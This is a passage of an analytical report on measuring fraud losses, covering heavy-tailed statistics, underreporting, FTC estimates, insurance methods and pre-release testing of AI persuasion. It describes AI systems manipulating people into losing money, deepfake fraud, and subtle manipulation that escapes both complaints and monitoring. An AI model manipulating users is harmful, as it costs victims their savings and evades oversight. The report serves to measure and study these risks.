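| FTC identity theft survey, 2006 | $500 | $1,882 | 3.8 | 51% | 24% |
| Gartner phishing survey, 2007 | $200 | $857 | 4.3 | 56% | 27% |
| US fraud survey, 2017 | $200 | $1,090 | 5.5 | 64% | 31% |
| FBI complaints with a loss, referred to police | $575 | $5,580 | 9.7 | 78% | 42% |
| FTC reports, people aged 60 and over, 2025 | $900 | $24,400 | 27 | 92% | 60% |

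The ratio is a useful warning sign, but it measures concentration poorly because the implied share depends heavily on the assumed distribution. Florêncio and Herley assume a Pareto distribution and, after rounding the ratio up to 4.5, estimate that the top 1% account for 59% of phishing losses. A lognormal distribution would roughly halve that share.

In the FTC's 2025 figures for older people, the 5.5% who lost more than $100,000 bore 70% of the losses. A Pareto distribution with a ratio of 27 would put their share at 95%, and a lognormal one would put it at 83%. Both overstate how concentrated the losses were, but the lognormal is closer.

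Florêncio and Herley also say that mean US wealth is about 4.12 times the median, but that figure is the ratio of the mean to the minimum. Under their model, the mean is 2.4 times the median. Correcting the error strengthens their case, because phishing losses are then much more concentrated than wealth, not slightly more.

### Two answers worth $37 billion

The FTC's *2006 Identity Theft Survey Report* (2007) is based on interviews with 4,917 adults. Identity theft often involves stolen details rather than a deceived victim, but the statistical problem is the same. Of the respondents, 3.7% had discovered a theft in 2005, which implies 8.3 million victims nationally. Thieves obtained an average of $1,882 from each, or $15.6 billion in total.

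The FTC had left two answers out of that average. One respondent reported a loss of $999,999 but was describing intellectual property theft. Another reported $485,000, which seemed inconsistent with the rest of the interview. Including only the second answer would have raised the national total to $27.9 billion. According to Florêncio and Herley, including both would have added $37.3 billion, more than tripling the estimate.

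Dropping the first answer was clearly right. The second is harder to judge because some people do lose $485,000, and a researcher who discards every implausibly large loss will discard some of the worst real ones. The FTC's report partly addresses this by giving medians and high percentiles. Half of victims reported that the thief took at least $500, and 5% reported at least $13,000.

A single answer matters so much because researchers scale it up to the whole population. If 1,000 respondents represent 200 million adults, each stands for 200,000 people, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national estimate. The survey would also include few victims, only 20 if 2% of respondents had lost money. If losses were as concentrated as US wealth, the largest of those 20 losses would account for about 48% of the total.

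One remedy is to sample the tail more heavily. The Federal Reserve's survey of household wealth added 438 households from two very wealthy groups to a random sample of 3,824. Fraud researchers have no list of people with large losses, but they might be able to use bank records of large transfers instead. An AI developer could examine a larger share of the conversations that mention large payments, then weight them to match their true share of all conversations.

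### Why errors do not cancel

In many surveys, people who overstate something roughly balance those who understate it. This doesn't hold for losses, because a reported loss can't be less than zero but has no upper limit. If a person who lost r dollars reports f dollars in a survey of n people, the error changes the mean by (f − r)/n. The error can lower the mean by at most r/n but can raise it by any amount.

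Suppose ten people lost $500 each, and an interviewer records one of the losses as $50,000. Even if the other nine deny losing anything, the recorded total is $50,000, ten times the true total of $5,000. Errors in the answers of people who lost nothing can only raise the estimate. If 1% of the population are victims and another 1% invent a loss, half the reported losses are false.

Florêncio and Herley compare fraud surveys with surveys of sexual behaviour. Men report three to nine times as many opposite-sex partners as women do, although the averages must be equal in a closed population with equal numbers of men and women. The gap almost disappears among the 90% of respondents who report fewer than 20 partners, so a few men with very high answers seem to create most of it. Fraud surveys rarely have a second group whose answers could reveal the same kind of error.

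However, their conclusion that the bias is always upward is too strong. Victims may hide large losses out of shame. When losses are heavy-tailed, most small samples also miss the rarest and largest ones, even if everyone answers honestly, so a survey is likely to underestimate the average somewhat. Occasionally, a sample will include one of those losses and the survey will greatly overestimate the average.

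### Averages that do not settle

A Pareto distribution has an infinite variance if its density exponent is 3 or less, and an infinite mean if it is 2 or less. Any actual set of losses has a finite average, so these terms describe what happens as more data arrive.

When the variance is finite, quadrupling the sample halves the typical error in the average. With the exponent of 2.32 for US wealth, the variance is infinite and the error shrinks more slowly, roughly in proportion to n^(−0.24), so halving it takes about 17 times as many observations. This slower improvement doesn't show up in the usual formula for a margin of error, because the standard deviation within any sample is finite.

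If the mean is infinite, collecting more data does not help to estimate it. Newman explains that if researchers repeated such a study many times, most of the averages might be modest, but a few would be enormous. The average also tends to rise as the sample grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include an extreme loss.

Data breaches may behave this way. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (2010) estimates a tail index of 0.7, give or take 0.1, for the number of personal records lost per breach. At that index, the total grows in proportion to time to the power 1/0.7. Twenty years of breaches would expose about 2.7 times as many records as ten years, rather than twice as many, even if breaches became no more frequent.

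The largest loss grows as more losses are recorded, even when the mean is finite. With a density exponent of 2.32, the largest of 10,000 losses is typically almost six times the largest of 1,000. The largest loss so far is therefore a poor estimate of how large future losses could be, especially for a product whose number of users is growing quickly.

When losses have an infinite mean, sharing them can also make a huge loss more likely for each participant, as *Risk sharing for background risk models with infinite mean* (2026) explains. Suppose two companies with independent losses agree to split the total equally. Each company's share exceeds a very large amount x mainly when one of the two original losses exceeds 2x. If the tail index is b, the chance of this is about 2^(1−b) times the chance that a single company's loss exceeds x. This factor is 0.71 for an index of 1.5, so sharing makes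 a huge loss less likely for each company, but it is 1.23 for an index of 0.7, so sharing makes one more likely.

Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, is infinite whenever the mean loss is infinite, but value at risk remains finite. This weakens the case for preferring expected shortfall when losses are this heavy-tailed.

### How heavy are the tails of real losses?

The world contains a finite amount of money, so no financial loss can have an infinite mean. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, answer that infinite-mean models often fit the data better, and that imposing a maximum can give misleading results. With a maximum imposed, the mean depends mostly on that limit, which the analyst has probably never observed. For example, with a tail index of 0.7 and a minimum loss of $100, the mean is about $5,000 if the most anyone can lose is $1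 million, and about $21,000 if the maximum is $100 million.

Chen and Wang collect estimates of the tail index from many fields. An index of 1 or less implies an infinite mean.

| Type of loss | Tail index |
|---|---|
| Cyber losses | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Detected fraud in companies | 0.65 |
| Banks' operational losses, by business line | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| Most damage insurance in a Swiss regulatory document | 1 to 2 |

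The evidence for infinite means is weaker than the table might suggest. Six of the eight banking business lines had estimates below 1, but only two of the estimates were significantly below 1. The Swiss figures, which imply thinner tails, are default assumptions for insurers rather than new measurements. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) finds that cyber losses from 2008 to 2020 were mostly of the infinite-mean type, and warns that this could make them uninsurable. Insurers sell cyber cover anyway, no doubt partly because policy limits cap what they pay.

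Estimating the index also requires a judgement about how many losses to use. The common Hill method uses only the k largest. It averages the logarithms of their ratios to the smallest of the k, then divides one by that average. Increasing k gives more observations but brings in ordinary losses, which may not follow a power law. Chen and Wang mention using the top 1% to 5% of the data, which is only 10 to 50 people in a study of 1,000 victims. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) acknowledges that nobody can be certain any real dataset comes from an infinite-mean model.

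The FTC's counts of older fraud victims give a rough estimate of the tail index for scams. In 2024, 24,804 people reported losing more than $10,000, and 5,125 of them lost more than $100,000. The drop between those counts implies an index of about 0.7, similar to the figure for cyber losses. But those 5,125 people lost about $318,000 on average, which implies an index of about 1.5 for losses above $100,000.

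The tail therefore seems to get thinner among the largest losses, plausibly because people run out of savings. An analyst who saw only losses between $10,000 and $100,000 could wrongly conclude that the mean was infinite. A tail index of 1.5 still implies infinite variance, so the average would remain unstable. The data come from complaints rather than a random sample, and they are weak evidence about AI.

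### The worst year in a thousand

Bank regulators once relied on estimates of the far tail. Under the Advanced Measurement Approaches, banks could use their own models to decide how much capital to hold against operational losses. These losses come from failures of people, processes and systems or from outside events, and they include fraud by employees and outsiders. The Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2019) sets a standard comparable to the 99.9th percentile of losses over one year, a level that losses should exceed about once in a thousand years.

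The rules required at least five years of a bank's own data, or three when it first adopted the approach. Banks also had to use losses from other banks, experts' scenarios and information about their own controls. The Committee recognised that estimates based mainly on past losses could be unreliable when the tail was heavy and there were few losses, and it allowed banks to give scenarios more weight then.

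Tail indices for operational losses vary enough to make a large difference to estimates of extreme losses. Under a Pareto distribution with tail index b, the 99.9th percentile of individual losses is 10^(1/b) times the 99th. This is about 7 times for an index of 1.2 and about 27 times for an index of 0.7. Two banks with the same loss data could therefore reach very different capital requirements if they estimated different indices.

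In *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016), the Basel Committee proposed that banks stop using their own models to set capital requirements for operational risk. It said that the models were complex, that banks' practices varied too widely to compare, and that confidence in the resulting capital ratios had suffered. *Finalising Basel III* (2017) confirmed the decision. Some banks' capital requirements had failed to cover their losses in the financial crisis, and the models had difficulty predicting losses such as misconduct fines. The Committee also noted that banks have an incentive to make their risks look small when they use their own models. AI developers have a similar incentive when they test their own products.

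The replacement multiplies a measure based on a bank's income by a factor that reflects its losses over the previous ten years. Peters and two co-authors (2016) argued for keeping internal models and criticised the proposed formula as unstable and insensitive to risk. Their criticism has some merit, because a few extreme losses can dominate a ten-year average too. But a common formula at least prevents a bank from lowering its requirement by choosing a more convenient distribution.

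In March 2026, American regulators proposed dropping the approaches that rely on banks' internal models, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported on 1 December that the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise its new capital rules.

### Heartland and Arup

Heartland Tri-State Bank, a small agricultural lender in Kansas, failed in July 2023 after its chief executive, Shan Hanes, fell for a "pig butchering" scam. In this type of scam, a fraudster builds up the victim's trust, introduces a fake cryptocurrency investment and encourages larger and larger deposits. There is no indication that AI was involved. Hanes began with small transactions. He then sent about $47.1 million of the bank's money in ten wire transfers over less than six weeks, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material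 Loss Review of Heartland Tri-State Bank* (2024). The bank had about $139 million in assets.

Little in Heartland's earlier records suggested a loss this large. In April 2022, the bank sent 16 wires, and only one exceeded $1 million. The ten wires in 2023 ranged from $1.4 million to $10.3 million. Six broke the bank's daily limits, but employees approved them anyway. Anyone who modeled Heartland's losses by assuming its controls would work would have missed the main cause of the failure.

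The size of the loss also depends on whose losses count. The failure cost the federal deposit insurance fund $54.2 million, according to Bank Director, and the bank's investors lost their entire investment. Hanes was both a victim and an offender. He pleaded guilty to embezzlement and was sentenced to more than 24 years in prison, according to a Justice Department statement published by the Federal Reserve OIG (2024). The largest loss is $47.1 million if the scam is treated as one event, but $10.3 million if each wire is treated separately, which makes the tail look thinner.

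The theft from Arup, a British engineering firm, did involve AI. In early 2024, Hong Kong police said an employee had joined a video call with people who appeared to be the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues. These people were deepfakes, realistic imitations made with AI. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, or about £20 million.

One such theft can greatly raise an insurer's average claim. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 transfer fraud claims averaging £83,000, the average Coalition reported for claims that began with a compromised email account. Adding a loss the size of Arup's would raise the number of claims by 0.1% and the average by about 24%.

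Hanes and the Arup employee both sent money that belonged mostly to other people. A retired person who talks to a chatbot at home may lose no more than their savings, but Hanes's and the employee's own savings would have been a poor guide to how much could be lost. Heartland's losses kept growing until it had nearly exhausted its ability to borrow. When an AI system manipulates people at work, the possible loss is limited by how much money those people can move, including by persuading colleagues to ignore the rules.

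## How much harm goes unreported, and how does that bias the figures?

Thefts as large as those at Heartland and Arup are hard to hide, but most frauds are much smaller, and most victims never tell a regulator or the police. Complaint data therefore understate how common fraud is. They also overstate the average loss, because people who lose a lot seem to report more often than people who lose a little. Multiplying every figure by the same number would correct for underreporting only if every victim were equally likely to report.

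### Whom victims tell

Anderson (2021), in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, used FTC surveys from 2005, 2011 and 2017 to find out where victims take their complaints.

| Whom victims told | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Anyone beyond family and friends | 45% |
| The seller or manufacturer | 30% |
| A bank, card company or other payment provider | 12% |
| A government body | under 3% |
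| A Better Business Bureau (a private complaints service) | just over 2% |

About half of the complaints to government went to the local police or a local consumer agency, so only 1.5% of victims complained to either. Complaint rates also varied by type of fraud. Around 20% of debt-relief fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, but less than 1% of people who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product did.

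The crime surveys give much higher reporting rates. Morgan found that about one in seven American victims told the police, and ONS estimates that slightly fewer than one in seven frauds in England and Wales reach the police or the national fraud reporting centre. Much of the difference comes from who counts as a victim. The FTC's 2017 survey found about 40 million American victims, while Morgan's stricter definition gave 3.0 million. The two surveys still imply roughly similar numbers of people who went to the local authorities, since Anderson's 1.5% of 40 million is 600,000 and a seventh of 3.0 million is about 430,000.

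None of this reveals much about large losses, because half of the victims in the FTC's 2017 survey lost $100 or less. Raval (2018), in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, took a more direct approach. He obtained customer records from nine legal cases against companies and compared the number of victims with the number of complaints about each company in the FTC's database. Six of the nine cases show the range:

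| Case | Victims | Average loss | Complaints per 1,000 victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Case B" (business not disclosed) | 12.3 million | $40 to $90 | 0.35 |
| Ideal (payday loan applications) | 2.0 million | $30 to $40 | 0.70 |
| Platinum (payday loan applications) | 69,576 | $110 | 7.3 |
| PHLG (money transfers for imposter scams) | 2,641 | $500 | 109 |
| AdvStrategy (business opportunity) | 11,361 | $2,200 | 28 |
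| MoneyNow (business opportunity) | 1,801 | $2,800 | 144 |

MoneyNow's victims complained roughly 400 times as often as Case B's. AdvStrategy's victims complained only a fifth as often as MoneyNow's, though they lost nearly as much on a similar product. The size of the loss clearly affects how often victims complain, but it can't be the only factor.

These rates are probably higher than the rates for fraud in general. Raval included only companies with at least 150 complaints, and officials are less likely to pursue a company that nobody complains about. However, the database normally deletes complaints after five years, so it may have lost some before he counted them, which would lower the rates.

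### Why victims stay silent

Victims may not think a small loss is worth the trouble of filling in a form, but reporting a large one quickly can sometimes save the money. Almazora reports that the FTC referred 680 high-loss reports to the FBI in 2025. The FBI's recovery team could act on 200 of them, involving $18.7 million, and banks froze more than $10.8 million.

Shame discourages reporting, and a larger loss may well be more embarrassing. The FTC has also heard at its workshops that some people distrust the government, don't know where to complain or doubt that complaining would help. Fraudsters encourage silence too. Novak (2026), in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*, describes a Michigan woman in her 70s who lost $175,000 to someone posing as the actor Johnny Depp. The scammers told her to keep the payments secret from her family, and it was her child who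 complained to the FTC.

Other victims don't know that anyone has deceived them. In Operation Level Up, the FBI looks for people caught in ongoing cryptocurrency investment scams and warns them. According to Retirement Scam Guide's *The Scale of Elder Fraud in 2025*, the operation had notified 8,103 people, and 77% of them were unaware of the scam. The FBI was looking for scams still in progress, so the share who are unaware must be lower among all victims. But these people had a lot to lose, as the operation prevented an estimated $511 million in losses, or about $63,000 per person.

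Willingness to report also varies between communities. Raval estimates that, for a given number of victims, complaints fall by 61% as the Black share of an area's population goes from zero to 100%, and by 43% for the Hispanic share. Lack of information doesn't seem to explain this, because the gap was there whether people had lost tens of dollars or thousands. Distrust of government doesn't explain it well either, since complaints to the private Better Business Bureaus had the same pattern. He favours a more general lack of social trust as the explanation. After he corrected for the difference in reporting, the estimated rate of victimisation in heavily Black areas was more than three times that in areas with few Black residents, although complaint rates differed only slightly. An agency that sent investigators wherever complaints were most common would neglect some of the places with the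 most victims.

### How the FTC adjusts for missing reports

The FTC's latest annual report to Congress on older consumers, from October 2026, estimates that they lost between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion to fraud in 2025, according to Rijo. They had reported losing about $3 billion.

The FTC (2025) set out the method in the previous year's report, using losses from 2024. The FTC starts with the $12.8 billion of losses reported by people of all ages, including some reported to the FBI. Many reports don't give an age, so the FTC assumes that, for losses of a similar size, people who leave out their age are as likely to be over 60 as people who give it. That attributes about $5.3 billion to older people, more than twice the FTC's headline figure of $2.4 billion, which leaves out the FBI complaints and the reports without an age.

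The FTC then sorts the losses by size and divides each group's total by an assumed reporting rate. If victims report 2% of the losses in a group, each reported dollar represents an estimated $50 in losses. The table repeats the calculation for older people, using the FTC's rounded figures.

| Size of loss | Reported | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $34m | $1.7bn (2.0% reported) | $1.7bn (2.0% reported) |
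| $1,000 to $10,000 | $221m | $3.3bn (6.7% reported) | $3.3bn (6.7% reported) |
| $10,000 or more | $5.1bn | $5.1bn (100% reported) | $76bn (6.7% reported) |
| Total | $5.3bn | $10.1bn | $81bn |

The published high estimate is $81.5 billion, and the small difference comes from rounding. The two estimates differ in a single assumption, the share of losses of $10,000 or more that victims report. If that share is r, the total in billions of dollars is roughly

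T = 5.0 + 5.1/r

At a reporting rate of 50%, the total loss is about $15 billion, and at 20% it is about $30 billion. Most of the FTC's range therefore corresponds to rates below 20%. An error of a few percentage points in the reporting rate changes the total much more when few people report than when most do.

Neither a 100% nor a 6.7% reporting rate is very believable for large losses. The rate can't be 100%, because Operation Level Up found thousands of people who could not have reported a large loss because they didn't know about it. The 6.7% comes from cases with average losses of a few thousand dollars, and people who have lost their retirement savings presumably have more reason to complain. As a rough check, Morgan's survey put 2017 losses at $3.2 billion, about 3.5 times the $905 million reported to the FTC. For losses by people of all ages in 2024, the FTC's low estimate is 2.4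 times the reported amount and its high estimate is about 15 times. The survey used a narrower definition of fraud and probably missed some of the largest losses, so 3.5 is likely too low, but it gives some reason to doubt the high estimate.

The high estimate rose by 47% between 2024 and 2025, the low estimate by 32% and reported losses by 25%. If the method didn't change, the gap between the two estimates implies that reported losses of $10,000 or more, adjusted for missing ages, rose from about $5.1 billion to $7.6 billion. Quoting only the high estimate would make the growth look much faster than quoting only the reports.

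### Two percentages from nine cases

The FTC took its reporting rates of 2.0% and 6.7% from Raval's nine cases. The first is a simple average across the six cases with average losses below $1,000, and the second is a simple average across the three with larger losses, so a case with 2,641 victims counts as much as one with 12.3 million.

The 2.0% average depends heavily on PHLG. Without it, the average for the other five low-loss cases is 0.26%. Using that rate would raise the estimate for small losses by older people from $1.7 billion to about $13 billion, and more than double the FTC's low estimate. Pooling all the victims in the six cases gives a lower rate still, about 0.05%, because Case B then dominates. It isn't obvious which average is best. A simple average limits the influence of one enormous case, but it also lets one small case change the result a lot.

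As the FTC says, its range depends on the reporting rate for large losses. The rate for small losses is just as uncertain, but both estimates set it at 2.0%, so the range doesn't reflect that uncertainty. The true cost could lie outside the range.

*The Scam Economy*, from the advocacy group Consumer Federation of America, multiplies all losses reported to the FBI in 2025 by 7.1 to reach $148.2 billion. This in effect assumes that victims report about 14% of losses, whatever their size. The method is simple and gives a believable total, but it can't correct the mix of small and large losses. If victims report only one in fifty small frauds but nearly half of large ones, small frauds are still as underrepresented after the multiplication as before.

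There is no official figure for how much harm goes unreported. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended a government-wide estimate and a common definition of scams. The FBI disagreed with both recommendations.

### What missing reports do to each measure

Suppose 10,000 people each lose $100 and 2% of them report it, while 100 people each lose $20,000 and 40% of them report it.

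| | True figure | In the reports | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | 10,100 | 240 | 42 times too low |
| Total loss | $3.0m | $820,000 | 3.7 times too low |
| Mean loss | $297 | $3,417 | 11.5 times too high |
| Victims who lost over $10,000 | 100 | 40 | 2.5 times too low |

The count of victims is the least accurate figure, because most victims had small losses, which people report less often. The total loss is more accurate, because people who report fairly often lost two-thirds of the money. The number of people who lost more than $10,000 is the most accurate, which is another advantage of publishing counts above a threshold.

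For any group of victims, the error in the mean is

reported mean / true mean = 1 + Cov(r, x) / (E[r] E[x])

where x is a victim's loss, r is the chance that the victim reports it, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when people with larger losses are more likely to report. If everyone is equally likely to report, the covariance is zero and the mean is correct, however few people come forward.

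Underreporting can reverse a ranking of chatbots by how many people they harm. For example, 2% of people who lose $100 might complain, compared with 40% of people who lose $20,000. A chatbot that cost 1,000 people $100 each would then attract 20 complaints, while one that cost 100 people $20,000 each would attract 40. The first chatbot would have harmed ten times as many people but drawn half as many complaints.

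Changes in reporting rates can also distort trends over time. If a publicity campaign doubled the reporting rate for small losses to 4%, reports would rise from 240 to 440 and the mean reported loss would fall by 44%. Fraud would appear more common and less severe, even though only people's willingness to report it had changed. The FTC cites a study by Grosz and Raval which found that a redesign of the agency's reporting website substantially increased the number of reports, with the largest increase among older people.

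Uneven reporting can also make the tail look heavier than it is. If the reporting rate is proportional to x^δ, where x is the size of the loss, losses with a tail index of b will have an index of b − δ in the reports. In the example, the reporting rate rises 20-fold while the loss rises 200-fold, so δ is about 0.57. Losses with a true index of 1.5 would then appear to have an index of about 0.93, low enough to imply an infinite mean. The distortion has to fade among the largest losses, because no reporting rate can exceed 100%. This could partly explain why the FTC's data on older people imply an index of 0.7 for losses between $10,000 and $100,000 but 1.5 for losses above that.

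### Reports that come late and reports that never come

Insurers have a well-developed method for a related problem, estimating the losses that customers have suffered but not yet claimed for at the end of a year. They call these losses "incurred but not reported" and set money aside for them. The usual method, called the chain ladder, assumes that claims from recent years will arrive with the same delays as claims from earlier ones.

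The small example below shows the number of claims an insurer had received by the end of 2025. Each row covers losses from one year, and the columns give the running total of claims.

| Year of loss | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 150 | 165 |
| 2024 | 120 | 180 | ? |
| 2025 | 140 | ? | ? |

The insurer works out how much the totals grow from one column to the next. For 2023 and 2024 together, claims grew from 220 after one year to 330 after two, a factor of 1.5. For 2023 alone, they grew from 150 after two years to 165 after three, a factor of 1.1. The insurer forecasts 180 × 1.1 = 198 claims for 2024 and 140 × 1.5 × 1.1 = 231 for 2025. If no claims arrive after the third year, it should expect 18 more for 2024 and 91 more for 2025. At an average cost of $10,000, it would set aside $1.09 million.

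The method can't estimate harms that nobody will ever report. If only 2% of victims ever come forward, every number in the triangle is 2% of what it should be, but the factors of 1.5 and 1.1 are unchanged because the 2% cancels out. The forecast for 2025 is still 231 reports, when there may have been 11,550 victims. This is a problem for a regulator that wants to know how many people a chatbot has harmed, but not for an insurer, which pays only for losses that people claim.

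The chain ladder could still help with delayed reports of AI manipulation. A victim of a long investment scam may not discover the loss for months, so a recent model will look safer than an older one because its victims have had less time to notice. But the method needs a few years of data in which reporting delays stay stable, and developers often replace a model within months. To use it on a new model, they would have to assume that its victims take as long to complain as the old model's victims did.

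### Manipulation that nobody notices

People don't report manipulation when they believe the decision was their own. Akbulut and colleagues could detect Gemini's influence because they had a control group. A person who buys a useless food supplement after a similar conversation at home has no such comparison, and may never connect the purchase with the chatbot or find out that the supplement is useless.

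Skilful manipulation may produce fewer complaints than clumsy manipulation because fewer of its victims realise it happened. Suppose one model manipulates 1,000 people, 60% of whom realise it, and another manipulates 2,000 people, 20% of whom do. If a tenth of those who realise it complain, the first model receives 60 complaints and the second receives 40. The second is twice as harmful by frequency, but a regulator relying on complaints would think it safer. Complaints are likely to be even less useful for measuring manipulation that costs victims no money, such as making someone dependent on a companion chatbot.

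Some complainants also don't mention AI, which already affects the FBI's count. If only one in five mentions it, the 60 and 40 complaints produce 12 and 8 records of AI manipulation. Novak notes that the FTC's October 2026 report has no figures on scams that use AI.

The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) multiplies the FBI's $893 million figure for AI-enabled fraud by 7.1 to get an adjusted figure of $6.3 billion. The FBI's total already includes the AI-related losses, although the group describes the $6.3 billion as an addition to the $148.2 billion. A more basic problem is that the multiplier adjusts only for people who never complained, not for errors in the FBI's count of AI-related complaints. The true figure could be several times higher, but there is no good way to estimate how many times.

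### Incident databases

Some organisations collect cases of harm from AI without waiting for victims to complain. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, draws mainly on news reports and groups those about the same event into one incident. The OECD has a similar monitor that uses software to find incidents in the news.

These databases are good evidence that a kind of harm can happen. The theft from Arup alone was enough to show companies the danger of deepfaked video calls. The databases also preserve details of how each harm came about, which a complaint total does not. And the largest loss they record is a lower limit on the worst case.

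Incident databases that rely on news reports are poor evidence of frequency. Journalists write about cases that are new, shocking or already in court, so a single death will probably enter a database while 20,000 losses of $50 may not. The hundredth romance scam run by a chatbot is also less newsworthy than the first, so the number of recorded incidents could fall while the number of victims grew. One entry can cover one person or a million. The databases also do not record how many people used each system without harm, so nobody can turn the counts into rates.

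### Developers' misuse reports

AI companies can see how fraudsters use their models, which victims can't. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on accounts they have banned for scams, influence operations and other misuse. These reports can reveal manipulation that no victim noticed, and the company knows for certain that a model was involved.

AI companies usually don't see what happens after someone misuses their models. In August 2025, Anthropic described a Telegram bot that used Claude, among other models, to help its more than 10,000 monthly users write messages for romance scams. But the fraudsters sent the messages elsewhere, so the number of users doesn't measure how many victims there were or how much they lost.

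OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people use ChatGPT up to three times as often to identify scams as to carry them out. This compares how often each use happens, not how much good or harm it does. Someone who checks a suspicious text message protects one person, while a fraudster can send the same script to thousands.

OpenAI has used a six-point scale to rate the impact of influence operations. None of the five operations in its May 2024 report scored above two. The scale is a useful attempt to measure severity without relying on victims' reports, but it mostly measures how far the material spread, and a message can reach many people without changing anyone's mind.

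The number of banned accounts is also hard to interpret because it rises both when misuse increases and when a company gets better at detecting it. A company that doesn't look for misuse will have nothing to report, and companies choose which cases to publish. Criminals who run a downloadable model on their own computers leave no record with its developer.

A developer could get closer to the true number of victims by comparing two incomplete lists, as ecologists do when they estimate the size of an animal population. Suppose 200 users complain of manipulation by a chatbot, automated monitoring flags conversations with 500 users, and 20 people appear on both lists. Monitoring caught 10% of those who complained. If it also caught 10% of all victims, there were 5,000 of them. This estimate requires that the flagged users really are victims, and that people who complain are no more or less likely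 to be flagged than other victims. The second condition will often fail, because crude manipulation is easier both for victims to notice and for monitoring to detect. The overlap is then too large, and the estimate too low. The estimate would also leave out people whose manipulation was too subtle for either them or the monitoring to detect.

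## Can tests before release detect rare, large harms?

Complaints, surveys and incident databases record harm only after it has happened. A developer would rather know before release that one user in 100,000 will lose their savings because of a new chatbot. But a test with a few thousand participants probably won't include anyone who would lose that much, so finding no such losses may be very weak evidence that they won't happen after release.

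### What a clean result rules out

Suppose each user of a chatbot has the same small chance p of suffering a serious harm, independently of everyone else. The chance that all n people in a test escape harm is (1 − p)^n. At the usual 95% confidence, the highest p that a clean result leaves open is the one that would produce a clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

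The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons, some of whom were claiming complication rates of zero. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but not one of 2%. The shortcut works well when n is above 30.

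The Gemini 3 Pro study by Akbulut and colleagues had 10,101 participants, but it divided them among nine experiments with three conditions each, or about 374 people per group. If nobody in a group suffered a serious harm, the upper bound on the rate of serious harm would be 3/374, or 0.8%, which is 8,000 of every million users.

Pooling the roughly 6,700 people who talked to Gemini would lower the bound to 0.045%, or 450 per million. But that bound would apply only to the average across three countries, three topics and two sets of instructions. The risk could be much higher in one of those groups.

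To rule out a harm rate of 1 in 100,000, a developer would need to test 300,000 people in a single group, about 30 times as many as in the whole study, and find no cases of harm. Even if the true rate were one in a million, there would be a 26% chance of at least one case in that group. With one case, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 4.7/n, and the developer would need about 474,000 people to reach the same conclusion.

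A bound of 0.8% means that a test of this size couldn't tell 0.8% from zero. It doesn't suggest that Gemini seriously harms 0.8% of people, though such bounds are easy to mistake for estimates. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, explains that regulatory guidance has companies use 3/n to classify how common a side effect is when it appears only after approval. This can make the side effect look more common than it is.

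### Losses that an experiment cannot produce

The rule of three applies only to harms that could have occurred in the test. Ethical limits capped losses in the Gemini study at a few dollars, so adding participants would not have revealed a loss of $50,000.

Suppose two models each persuade 10% of participants to hand over a $3 bonus. Outside the laboratory, everyone the first model manipulates loses $100. The second model's victims also lose $100 each, except for one in a hundred, who loses $100,000. The second model's expected loss is about $110 per user, compared with $10 for the first, but the experiment would give identical results for both, even with a million participants. Its exceedance curve stops at $3, the most a participant can lose, so researchers can't use it to estimate how heavy the tail of larger losses is.

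Bigger bonuses would extend the curve only a little. Paying $300 to each of 374 people would cost about $112,000 per group, and $300 is still far less than many people's savings. People may also be more careless with money an experimenter has just given them than with their own. Researchers can make hypothetical stakes as large as they like, but then participants risk nothing, as in MakeMePay.

Short experiments also miss slow manipulation. Participants had to exchange at least five messages with Gemini, whereas the scam that ruined Heartland Tri-State Bank ran for weeks. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that future studies cover romance, companionship, mental health and techniques aimed at vulnerable people. Those are plausibly the settings with the largest losses per victim and the hardest to study ethically.

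### A vulnerable 2%

An average effect can hide a small group of people who are easy to manipulate. Suppose one model raises everyone's chance of sending money by one percentage point. Another has no effect on 98% of people but persuades half of the remaining 2% to send money. Both models have an average effect of one percentage point.

A study the size of Akbulut and colleagues' would probably miss both effects. If 12% of people send money anyway, researchers need about 17,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 13%. Even if they detected it, they couldn't tell from the average which kind of model they had.

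The rule of three also applies to subgroups, but these are often tiny. Two per cent of 374 people is seven or eight. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives an exact formula for early medical trials, which is better than the rule of three for samples this small. With this formula, if none of seven vulnerable people is harmed, the upper bound on their risk is 35%.

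The two models look more different when people use them repeatedly. The table assumes that 1,000 users each have ten independent conversations.

| | Everyone slightly affected | 2% strongly affected |
|---|---|---|
| Successful manipulations | 100 | 100 |
| People manipulated at least once | 96 | 20 |
| People manipulated three or more times | about 0.1 | 19 |

If each success costs the victim $1,000, the total loss is $100,000 in both cases. But the second model's 20 victims lose an average of $5,000 each, while most of the first model's victims lose $1,000. Researchers who tested the same people several times could therefore tell the models apart.

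Recruiting vulnerable people directly would require far fewer participants. About 20 people per group would usually be enough to detect an effect of 50 percentage points. But researchers would first have to know who is vulnerable, and fixed traits such as age would identify only some of the people at risk. A recently bereaved person, for example, might be easy to manipulate for a few months and no easier than anyone else a year later. Researchers would also be deliberately exposing vulnerable people to manipulation.

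### Models that learn whom to manipulate

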